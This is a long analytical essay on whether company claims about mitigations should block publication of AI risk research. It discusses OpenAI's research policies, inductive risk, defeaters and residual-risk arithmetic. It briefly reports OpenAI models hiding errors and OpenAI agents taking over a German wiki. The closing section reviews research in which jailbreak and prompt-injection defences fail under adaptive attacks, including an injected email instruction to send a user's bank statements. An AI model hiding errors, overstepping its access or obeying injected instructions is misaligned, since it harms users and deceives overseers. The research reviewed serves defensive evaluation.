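At OpenAI, the argument has been about economics. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research that made AI look bad for the economy, and at least three other outlets retold the story. Parts of the account are documented or on the record. After Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon sent staff a message that *Wired* saw. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025),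 Kwon wrote that he didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was also the leading "actor in the world" deploying AI, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports the practical conclusion that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on such subjects.

OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander told *Wired* that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's work covered "societal impacts or disruptions" as well as benefits. Miles Brundage had complained under his own name when he resigned as head of policy research in 2024. In a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI's outputs were now "reviewed from so many different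 angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He was complaining about caution and delay, and didn't say that anyone had suppressed a finding.

The more serious allegations come from people *Wired* didn't name. Four sources said at least two members of the economics team had left in frustration. Sources also quoted Cunningham's farewell message, in which he wrote that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Others said OpenAI now preferred to publish flattering results, such as a finding that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

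Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, reported more of the story in an essay in *The New York Times* on 30 April 2026. She interviewed more than 50 people for it, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026). The political scientist Kyle Saunders reviewed the essay's sources in *AI Politics 13*. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and to whom Chatterji reports, told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Several unnamed people told her that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research. These covered AI's effects on the environment, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Unnamed sources also put the policy most bluntly, saying the company was "not going to release something about a problem until we have a solution".

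Saunders later calls this Lehane's rule, which goes a little beyond the evidence, since the only words Lehane put his name to were about physics. A preference for applied work is also respectable. Even Saunders, who disapproves of the whole affair, concedes that it may be premature to forecast the long-run effects of a three-year-old technology, though it is less clear why a study of who uses ChatGPT would count as theoretical.

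In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were "about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he had been told he was fired over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate an incident. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. One lawyer quoted by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, declined to judge the firings until more was known about what the researchers had shared and with whom, which still seems right.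 Nobody involved has said that a mitigation claim played a part, so the case is relevant here only because it may affect what employees dare to tell outsiders.

Some evidence also favours OpenAI. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, in some cases by hiding errors, under a new framework for reporting misbehaviour. A company that published only solved problems would be unlikely to do that. However, the framework followed an embarrassing incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the public learned of it from independent researchers. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, or for months, according to Nolan.

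### How much an interest should count

A defender of company review can answer that an interested party may still be right. Google's researchers had good reason to want a lower carbon estimate, but their correction was still good. The people who build a fix usually know the most about it. Critics have interests too, since alarming papers get more attention than reassuring ones.

Companies do not always play down the harm their products might do. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has published research in which users came to regret personal decisions they had handed over to its model, and experiments in which junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their own work less well. Saunders cites both, but points out that candour is part of Anthropic's brand and that the company holds other things back. Sun said in an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that the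 heads of both companies had toned down their warnings about jobs as they prepared to sell shares to the public. She took this as a sign that the earlier warnings were sincere, but it also suggests that a company's finances can change what it says about a danger even when the danger is the same.

A company's interest in a claim should limit how far anyone trusts it without checking, although the defender is right that the interest doesn't make the claim false. Google's carbon correction was persuasive because Google published its measurements and method, so a hostile reader could check the arithmetic. Google provided nothing similar to support its assertion that it had engineered its products to avoid the pitfalls of language models. Letting such a claim block publication makes this worse, because it prevents the claim from being tested by the people best placed to find a flaw in it, the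 paper's authors and readers.

### No problem without a solution

The rule that Sun's sources described at OpenAI and the duty to cite mitigations treat unsolved problems in opposite ways. The rule can sound like a stronger form of the duty because both tie the discussion of a harm to the discussion of its remedy.

A rule of "no problem without a solution" stops authors from publishing if they look for a mitigation and find none, whereas a duty to cite lets them publish and say that they found none. The stricter rule therefore blocks papers on harms that nobody knows how to prevent, which are the ones the public would most need to hear about. It also requires solutions that authors often can't supply. An economist who measures how many young programmers have lost work to AI can read up on retraining schemes in a week, but she can't end youth unemployment, and that doesn't make her measurement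 less accurate.

The rule would also distort the public's picture of risk. Suppose a company's researchers find 20 problems and its engineers solve five. If the company publishes only those five, no paper will contain an error, but outsiders who read them all will conclude that the company solves every problem it finds, when it solves only a quarter.

Combined with Google's objection, the rule gives reviewers a reason to reject almost any risk paper. A reviewer can call the paper out of date if the harm has a fix and premature if it doesn't. No company is known to have applied both objections as policy, but a reviewer who wants to stop a paper needs only one.

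Kwon gave the best reason for something like the rule. A university can describe a problem and leave it to others, but a company that causes the problem should do something about it, and it looks irresponsible if it announces the harm and carries on selling. This is a good reason for the company to work on solutions but a poor one for waiting to publish until it has them, since legislators, unions and other companies might find a solution sooner if they knew about the problem. In the message as reported, Kwon doesn't ask anyone to wait.

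Computer security offers a better precedent for delaying publication. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker first and keeps the details private until the flaw is fixed, because criminals could use them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, does this, but it usually gives the maker 90 days and then publishes even if there is no fix. The maker, who is responsible for the flaw, therefore doesn't decide how long the delay lasts. This reason for secrecy also doesn't apply to research such as a study of how many women use ChatGPT, which doesn't help anyone do harm.

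### What depends on the fix

Even if the mitigation claim is true and independent people have checked it, the inherent risk is worth publishing, because readers can then see how much they are relying on the fix.

Take two blocks of flats, in each of which fires injure one tenant a decade. The first is full of old wiring and would have ten injuries without its alarms, which prevent nine of them. The second is built of concrete and would have 1.25 injuries, of which its poor alarms prevent a fifth. The residual risk is the same in both, and a report that gave only that figure would treat the two buildings alike. But if the alarms fail, the first block goes from one injury to ten and the second from one to 1.25. Smaller failures matter too. For any drop in the effectiveness of a mitigation,

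increase in residual risk = inherent risk × drop in effectiveness

so if alarms in both blocks become ten percentage points less effective, the first block has one more injury a decade and the second an eighth of one. The owner of the first block ought to spend far more on batteries, and only the inherent risk would tell her so. Financial auditors work on the same principle. The international standard on the subject, revised in 2019, has them assess how likely an account is to contain an error before they consider the controls that might catch it.

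A mitigation can work so well that nobody knows how much depends on it. This happened with the Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine with hardware that physically blocked a dangerous beam. Because the manufacturer didn't know how much depended on this hardware, it left much of it out of the next model, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, and several died (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same software faults, which had only blown fuses because the hardware stopped the beam. A paper on the Therac-20's software faults would have met the correct objection that the hardware already dealt with them.

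The reply to this argument is that inherent risk can be hard to define, or even pointless to measure. Any machine is dangerous if enough of it is removed. A car without brakes would kill many people, but a paper on that risk is unnecessary because nobody is going to sell such a car. With a chatbot, it isn't obvious which version to measure. It could be the raw model before its developer has trained it to refuse anything, or the finished model without the filters that screen its answers. Authors who are free to choose can pick the version that makes the risk look highest.

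That is a fair criticism of papers that don't say which mitigations they have left out. The sensible ones to leave out are those that might go missing because they cost money, annoy customers or are easy to remove, which is true of a chatbot's filters but not of a car's brakes. But authors who follow this advice have to name the mitigation and say that they are setting it aside, so the argument defends only papers that mention the fix and describe the danger anyway.

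### Which mistake costs more

Nobody can be certain that a mitigation works, so a reviewer who decides about a paper will sometimes be wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on evidence that falls short of proof. The term comes from Hempel, but Richard Rudner had already made the main argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal amount of poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Anyone would want much better evidence before passing the drug.

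Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the claim that the hypothesis has that probability.

Heather Douglas gave a further answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she argued that scientists make such choices throughout their work, long before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many of the rats had tumours. The lowest count came from a review paid for by the paper industry, which discharged dioxin. Some slides were borderline,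 and a pathologist who counts these as tumours will raise more false alarms, while one who doesn't will miss more cancers. In her later work, Douglas held that values may affect how much evidence a person demands but may never replace evidence.

Jeffrey's advice doesn't help a reviewer much in any case, because a paper either appears or it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is still serious despite the fix. Let *S* be the cost of suppressing a warning that was true, and *O* the cost of publishing one that was out of date. Publishing does less expected damage when

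*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which is the same as *p* > *O* / (*S* + *O*)

If suppressing a true warning is ten times as bad as publishing a warning about a harm that is already fixed, the reviewer should accept the paper whenever the chance that the harm persists is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A veto would require the reviewer to be about 91% sure that the fix works, compared with 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad.

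The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppressing a warning about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice mostly hurts users if the problem persists, while publishing the warning after the problem is fixed mostly hurts the company, through lost sales and bad press. Suppose an outdated warning is four times as bad for the company as a suppressed one. The company would then favor publishing only if the chance that the harm persists is above 80%. A company reviewer and an outside reviewer could assess the same evidence honestly, agree that there is a 30% chance the harm persists, and reach opposite decisions. So a conflict of interest can bias a review even when nobody misrepresents the facts.

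The main reason to think suppression is the worse mistake is that it is harder to correct. Google's engineers could correct the carbon estimate because it had been published, although the correction came slowly and reached few of the people who had believed the estimate. If a company wrongly stops a paper, outsiders can't correct the decision because they don't know the paper exists.

Outdated or exaggerated warnings can do serious damage, though. In 1995 the British authorities warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Gigerenzer and colleagues described the result in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007). The warning was true, but the risk had risen only from about one in 7,000 women to about two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill in alarm, and there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England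 and Wales the following year. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than the pill did. A reviewer who stopped that warning could have prevented real harm.

But instead of stopping the warning or issuing it as it stood, the authorities could have given the two absolute numbers along with the doubling. Women would then have known both that the new pill was riskier and that the risk was small. Most risk papers can do the same. If a paper describes the fix and how well it seems to work, an outdated warning does much less damage, because readers can see what might have made it outdated. In the formula, this lowers *O*, and the threshold for publishing falls with it. With *S* at ten and *O* cut from one to a tenth, a reviewer would need to be 99% sure of the fix before a veto made sense.

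## The case for citing mitigations and weighing their evidence

To decide whether an outdated warning would be worse than a suppressed one, a reviewer needs some idea of how likely the fix is to work. People who hold the middle position want the paper's authors to make the first estimate. They think authors should find and cite the relevant mitigations, then lower their estimate of the risk by as much as the evidence for each one supports. A thoroughly tested fix might lower it by 95%, while a sentence in a press release might lower it by almost nothing, though the authors should still mention it. The evidence for a fix affects what the paper should conclude, but however strong it is, it doesn't determine whether the paper can be published.

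### Defeaters

In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens the support for a belief. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, can reasonably believe that all swans are white until they see a black one in Australia.

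An undercutting defeater stops a reason from supporting a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example from *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red, but not for someone who knows that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, since red things also look red in red light.

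Suppose researchers get a chatbot to recommend dangerous drug doses in a laboratory and conclude that patients will receive the same advice. The chatbot's maker might reply that the researchers tested the model without the filter that checks every answer patients see. That would undercut the argument, because the laboratory result would still be correct but readers could no longer infer much about patients from it. The maker might instead count the answers patients actually received and find hardly any dangerous ones, which would rebut the conclusion.

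Mitigation claims have defeaters too. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement removes the reason to believe Herbert, even though it isn't about swans, so it is reasonable again to think that all swans are white. Likewise, if the chatbot's maker tested its filter only in English, the laboratory result again counts as evidence about patients who write in Spanish.

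A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. When engineers examine one, they look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, compare this to searching a machine for hazards and recommend it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes. Some engineers also use the term "undermining defeaters", which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines as reasons to think that the evidence itself is unreliable. A fault in the software that scored the filter's tests would be an example.

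Pollock had long held that a defeater either defeats an argument or leaves it untouched. He changed his mind in 2001 after thinking about unfair lotteries. Suppose one ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If each of the nine other tickets has a good chance, it is very reasonable to believe that the unlikely ticket will lose. If there are instead thousands of other tickets, all also very unlikely to win, the same belief seems shakier, but not unreasonable. He concluded that a defeater too weak to defeat a belief can still lower its support, and called such defeaters diminishers. On the middle position, most mitigation claims are diminishers, and the task is to find out how much each one lowers support for the claimed risk.

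Philosophers still dispute how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon argued that undercutting a belief depends on a further belief about what the original one is based on. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo, 2018) defends Pollock against him. Either way, readers who don't know what a company's claim is based on will struggle to tell which facts would undercut it.

### True claims that miss the point

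A company's claim about a mitigation can be true but have little to do with the paper in question, for instance because it is about another version of the model. A company that trains its newest model to refuse dangerous questions may leave last year's model on sale. Or it may test a fix, update the model, and assume the fix still works. Pollock called the assumption that something is still true because it was true earlier "temporal projection". People need this assumption in daily life, but it can be wrong when something has changed.

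The claim may also concern another language or use. A filter trained on English questions may miss the same questions in Swahili, and a chatbot that reliably tells customers to see a doctor may behave differently when a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes.

The evidence for a mitigation often comes from a fixed set of test questions, while the risk paper is about harm in the real world. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that real tasks have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, which makes real harm difficult to predict from test scores. They add that developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, but the most severe harms can build up gradually. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. A test that scored each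 answer on its own could have missed much of what was wrong.

In other cases, researchers publish a method for reducing some harm and others cite it as a solution, but no company puts it in a product, perhaps because it is slow or makes the model worse at other things. Jeff Dean named no studies on mitigating bias, so his staff couldn't check whether any product used the methods he had in mind.

Finally, a fix that works well on average can still fail in the worst case. A fix that removes 90% of a chatbot's dosage errors might remove every error about adults and none about children, which would leave the risk described in a paper about children unchanged.

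A reviewer can avoid most of these mismatches by writing down exactly what the claim covers. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form for people who challenge safety cases. After reviewing 46 papers, they chose 16 things to record, including the version of the system, the conditions in which the challenge applies, the reasons for it, and the risk that remains after any mitigation. Someone who tells authors that a harm has been fixed is making a similar challenge to their argument and could use a similar form. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two systems, so they have shown that people can fill them in but not yet that the cards lead to better decisions.

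### The arithmetic

The effectiveness of the landlord's smoke alarms, 0.45, combined how well a working alarm prevents injuries with how many of the alarms worked. For AI systems it helps to separate three terms:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effect × probability that the effect lasts)

Coverage is the share of the risk that the mitigation applies to. Effect is the share of that covered risk that the mitigation removes while it works. The last term is the probability that it works throughout the period the paper is about. Every flat in the landlord's building had an alarm, so his calculation is 1 × 0.9 × 0.5, which is again 0.45.

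Other fields divide the problem in a similar way. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a cybersecurity standard, has analysts measure a safeguard's capability, coverage and reliability. For air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Emissions Inventory Guidance for Implementation of Ozone and Particulate Matter* (2017) separates how much pollution a device removes, how much of an industry's activity the controls cover, and how far practice falls short of ideal conditions.

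Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot without any safeguard would give 1,000 dangerous answers about drug doses in a year. Its maker truthfully announces a filter that stops 98% of the dangerous answers it checks. In the first case, the maker runs the chatbot only on its own servers, where the filter checks every answer, and outsiders retest the filter after each update. In the second, anyone can download the chatbot, and most people run it without the filter, so the filter checks only a fifth of the answers. The maker is also about to replace the model, and half of its past replacements made the filter useless.

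| | Own servers | Downloaded copies | Evidence that informs the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.20 | Records of where the filter runs, and of which versions and languages people use |
| Effect | 0.98 | 0.98 | Comparisons of harm with and without the filter, among the kind of users the paper is about |
| Probability that the effect lasts | 0.99 | 0.50 | Repeated tests after updates, and what became of similar fixes |
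| Dangerous answers left, out of 1,000 | 30 | 902 | |

The announcement is true in both situations. But if the chatbot ran only on the maker's servers, a paper that ignored the filter would exaggerate the danger more than 30-fold, so the reviewer has found a serious error. If people downloaded the chatbot, the paper would exaggerate the danger by about a tenth, and one sentence about the filter would be enough.

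The formula also helps people decide which disagreements are worth settling. Suppose a paper estimates the filter's effect at 0.90 and a reviewer thinks it is 0.99. On the maker's servers, those estimates give 109 and 20 dangerous answers, so the paper's authors and the reviewer should try to settle the disagreement. With downloaded copies, the estimates give 910 and 901, so it would be more useful to find out how many people use the filter.

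Because the terms multiply, a mitigation has to do well on all of them. To remove 95% of a risk, it needs about 0.983 on each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in part of an argument that an AI model couldn't help anyone carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and being 95% confident in all of it required being 99.3% confident in each. The paper notes that this applies to arguments that fail if any component fails, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Combining mitigations can help in a similar way. If two filters each stop 90% of dangerous answers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 99%.

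Pollock distrusted this sort of multiplication. If 100 independent premises are each 99% probable, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, yet engineers will use 100 measurements to work out the size of a girder. He thought an argument was as strong as its weakest link. That may be the right test of whether a belief is justified, but the formula counts dangerous answers, and the total includes both those the filter never checks and those it checks but misses.

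Most of the numbers will be guesses. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want AI companies to publish their estimates anyway, so that other people can criticise them. They examined five companies' safety frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and expect honest numbers to support that view, but people who don't share it can still want the numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score can look more precise than it is. Authors can address this by giving a range and the reason for it, such as "between 0.5 and 0.95, because nobody has tested the filter outside English". Barrett and colleagues found their own probabilities hard to estimate but thought that trying improved the safety case.

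### Two opposite mistakes about pollution

American officials have made both obvious mistakes in estimating emissions after pollution controls. Betterton and Bunn describe them in *How A State Agency Accounts For Underestimating Base-Year Point Source Emissions*, drawing on their experience compiling South Carolina's emissions figures. Before 1987, officials assumed that controls always worked as designed, and their estimates were much too low. The EPA then told them to assume that controls worked as designed only 80% of the time.

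Suppose a plant would emit 200 tons a year without controls and has a device designed to remove 99.5%. It would emit one ton according to the design, but 40.8 tons according to the EPA's rule. If the plant maintained its equipment well, its permit fees could be 40 times too high. Actual emissions depend on how often the device fails and how badly. If it stops completely for 5% of the year, the plant emits about 11 tons, but if removal only drops to 97.5% during that time, the plant emits 1.2 tons. The residual risk formula counts a failed fix as worthless, so it underrates fixes that only partly fail.

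South Carolina instead asked each plant how often its controls had failed and how well they worked at those times, and made a responsible official sign the answer. The plants had a financial interest in reporting few failures, and Betterton and Bunn don't describe any independent check. Still, an inspector can compare a signed figure for one plant with its records, which nobody can do with a national default. An author writing about AI risk would repeat the officials' mistake from before 1987 by crediting every safeguard with its advertised effect, or the EPA's mistake by discounting all safeguards by the same amount.

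### Reading a track record

The best starting point for estimating whether a new fix will last is the share of similar fixes that lasted, which statisticians call a base rate. If six out of ten comparable fixes stopped working within a year, a new one starts with a 40% chance of lasting a year, and evidence about that particular fix moves the figure up or down.

The chance that a fix still works depends on how much time has passed. A fix with a 95% chance of surviving each month has only a 54% chance of surviving a year. Pollock made the same point about temporal projection, which gives weaker support the older the observation is. Yet security analysts typically treat a safeguard's effectiveness as fixed, according to *Control Physiology*, which describes a simulation of how safeguards decay. Where a safeguard has no track record, safety standards offer a rough guide, which Ziosi and colleagues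 apply to AI. Safety that engineers build into a product is likely to last, while guards added afterwards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

Published failures don't give the base rate directly, because a researcher who breaks a famous defence has a publishable result, while one who attacks it for a month without success may not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies introduce 100 defences and 30 fail. If researchers publish papers on 27 of the failures and 14 of the 70 successes, then 66% of the defences in the literature failed, more than twice the true rate.

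Companies' own records can have the opposite bias, leaving out bad results. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, and might have been able to block publication of bad results. The main public databases of AI incidents also rely on voluntary reports. The most useful studies for estimating a base rate are those in which researchers chose the defences before knowing which would fail, then reported on all of them.

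It also matters whether a failure required a determined attacker or happened in ordinary use. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who asks one dangerous question has a 1% chance of getting an answer. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and a higher chance if he learns from his failures. Collman and colleagues write that covering 99% of possible attack routes can mean defending successfully only 1% of the time. Their figures are illustrative, and the point applies only if attackers can search for the gap and need to find it just once. A long record of successful attacks is therefore good evidence that attackers will get past the next defence, but poor evidence that a patient will accidentally get the wrong dose.

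Ordinary failures can also go unreported, so a lack of complaints is good evidence that a fix works only if people would notice it failing. Customers complain when a chatbot gets their flight time wrong, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program can't see how it treated the other applicants.

### Objections from both sides

People who oppose a veto can object that grading the evidence gives reviewers a new pretext for holding up a paper. A reviewer who previously had to claim that a harm was fixed can now dispute three numbers and demand a revision over each. Company reviewers will also tend to win these arguments, because the company has the records of where its safeguards run.

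As with missing citations, the best protection is to make reviewers work out what their objection would change. Gohar and colleagues ask challengers to state a rationale, partly to prevent frivolous challenges. Often the change will be small. If the filter checked 30% of the downloaded chatbot's answers instead of 20%, it would leave 853 dangerous answers instead of 902. A difference that small justifies correcting the paper but not rejecting it. A reviewer determined to stop a paper could still wear its authors down, and no formula can prevent that.

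People who would require authors to account for mitigations worry, conversely, that authors will dismiss fixes too easily. There is always some language that nobody has tested or some attack that nobody has tried, so an author can point to the gap and keep quoting the inherent risk. For example, if an author had corrected the size of the search in the carbon estimate but left out Google's unpublished hardware savings, the estimate would still have been almost five times too high.

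But a gap in the evidence takes away a reason to believe that a fix works without giving any reason to believe that it fails. The author should therefore widen the range of the estimate rather than assume the fix has no effect. In the carbon case, the author could have written that the search emitted about 15 tonnes on ordinary equipment, and probably less on Google's.

### What the disagreement depends on

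Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about facts, such as how often mitigation claims hold up when outsiders test them. If nine in ten did, authors could reasonably be expected to show that a harm survives its fix. If most failed within months, there would be little reason to trust a reviewer's assurance that a harm had been fixed. The rate may also differ so much between deliberate attacks and ordinary failures that no single rule suits papers on both.

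Another open question is whether outsiders can get evidence about the coverage and effect of mitigations. If they can't, requiring papers to show that a risk survives existing mitigations amounts to a veto. It also matters how long fixes last, because papers take months to publish and a safeguard that worked when an author cited it may have stopped working by then. Nobody in the Google dispute established whether reviewers who work for a system's maker judge the same evidence differently from other reviewers.

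## How defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have held up

Outsiders have probably tested claims about defences against deliberate attacks more than any other mitigation claims in AI. One group of researchers announces a defence, another tries to break it, and both publish their results. Broken defences are more likely to be published than sound ones, but the published results still give some idea of how far to trust a claim that a defence works.

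### What the tests measure

In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, somebody else attacks the user by planting text in material that the model reads. For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message might contain an instruction to send her bank statements to a stranger. The injection works if the assistant follows that instruction.

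Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of target tasks, on which a defence fails. The two shares can differ widely. If a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 50 times, and 60 of the requests get an answer exactly once, the attack success rate is 1.2% of attempts but 60% of tasks. A company could advertise the first figure while a critic quotes the second from the same test.

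The result also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and tailors the attacks to it. Static tests take few resources and are easy to repeat. They show whether a defence handles old attacks, but not how it handles real attackers, who change their methods when the old ones stop working.

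### Twelve defences, retested

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. It retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. None of the 12 held up in the adaptive retest, and the attack success rate was above 90% for most of them.

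Some of the defences rely on how the developer words or arranges the model's input. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources to warn the model not to obey any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. In a common test for AI agents, static attacks on these two defences had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, RPO, adds an instruction that its designers had optimised against earlier jailbreaks. Two adaptive methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

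The researchers found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked on models with and without these three defences. They also retested defences whose designers had trained a model on example attacks, hoping it would learn to resist new ones.

The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. They succeeded in every scenario in which the researchers compared them with static attacks, and the static attacks succeeded in none. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the scoring software.

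In static tests, Spotlighting cuts the success rate of prompt injection to about 1%, but a capable attacker succeeds about 95 times as often. A paper on prompt injection that included the 1% figure at a reviewer's suggestion would therefore have understated the risk from such an attacker.

However, Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a great deal of computing power, and wrote that they were studying whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. This approach comes from computer security, where designers assume an attacker knows the system and has ample resources. A cipher passes that test if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can carry out, so a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat in a day fails it.

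That standard suits ciphers, but it doesn't measure how well a defence works against ordinary users, which matters to many risk papers. Most people who might ask a chatbot for something dangerous won't rent a cluster of processors to get it, so a defence can fail the retest completely and still reduce the number of harmful answers they receive. The results also don't support a ranking of the defences, because the researchers largely followed each original paper's testing method. They chose the 12 to cover a range of techniques, so the share that failed isn't an estimate for defences in general.

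### Detectors in 2026

Some designers of defences run adaptive tests themselves. The JBShield paper adapts a well-known automated attack to evade its own detector, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity. It reports that none of these attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar got a very different result on the same model. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against a version of JBShield that tries to steer the model back towards refusing, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. The attack kept working when they recalibrated the detector several times, so they attributed the failure to the detector's design rather than its settings.

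Simple variations on the known attack had not beaten JBShield consistently, and Derya and Sunar went through three versions before they had one that did. JBShield's designers may therefore have reported their 0% honestly. An adaptive test shows what one team achieved with the ideas and time it had, so a better attacker's success rate can be higher but not lower. Designers also have less reason than a rival team to keep trying after the first few attacks fail.

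Derya and Sunar then built their own detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging because they had just shown they could break a detector of this general type. But they concentrated on one family of attacks and were again testing their own work.

A month later, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented another detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They first attacked older detectors. One of these, HiddenDetect, caught almost nothing once the attacks were tailored to it, and on Vicuna, a small open model, 90% of the attacks both escaped detection and got a harmful answer. Their own detector caught 85% of tailored attacks on Vicuna.

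An attack that escapes the detector can still fail, because the model may refuse anyway. The share of attacks that do harm is

share that succeed overall = share that fool the model × (1 − share detected)

If tailored attacks on the new detector fooled the model as often as those on HiddenDetect did, 13.5% (0.90 × 0.15) would succeed. That would be a large improvement on 90%, but still about one attack in seven. The evidence for both new detectors is a good result in a test by the people who built them, as it was for JBShield before Derya and Sunar examined it. An author who cites either detector should not give it much credit until someone else has tried to attack it.

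A detector's false alarms also matter, since a detector that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to make a cake in the shape of a bomb. On Llama 2, it wrongly flagged 2% of these questions and 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, while catching 95% of jailbreaks that weren't tailored to the detector. At the 5% rate, a company handling a million ordinary harmless prompts a day would block 50,000 of them, which few companies would accept.

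### Anthropic's classifiers

Companies that sell AI models don't expect to stop every attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 and wrote in its system card, a report on the model's safety tests, that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI said it aimed to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one. For safeguards like these, the time and effort needed to break them is more informative than whether they can be broken.

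Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed results for one such safeguard, a set of programs that read what users send to the model and what it writes back, and block dangerous content. Anthropic wrote rules about what is allowed, which permit a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. It then had its model Claude generate many examples and trained the classifiers on them.

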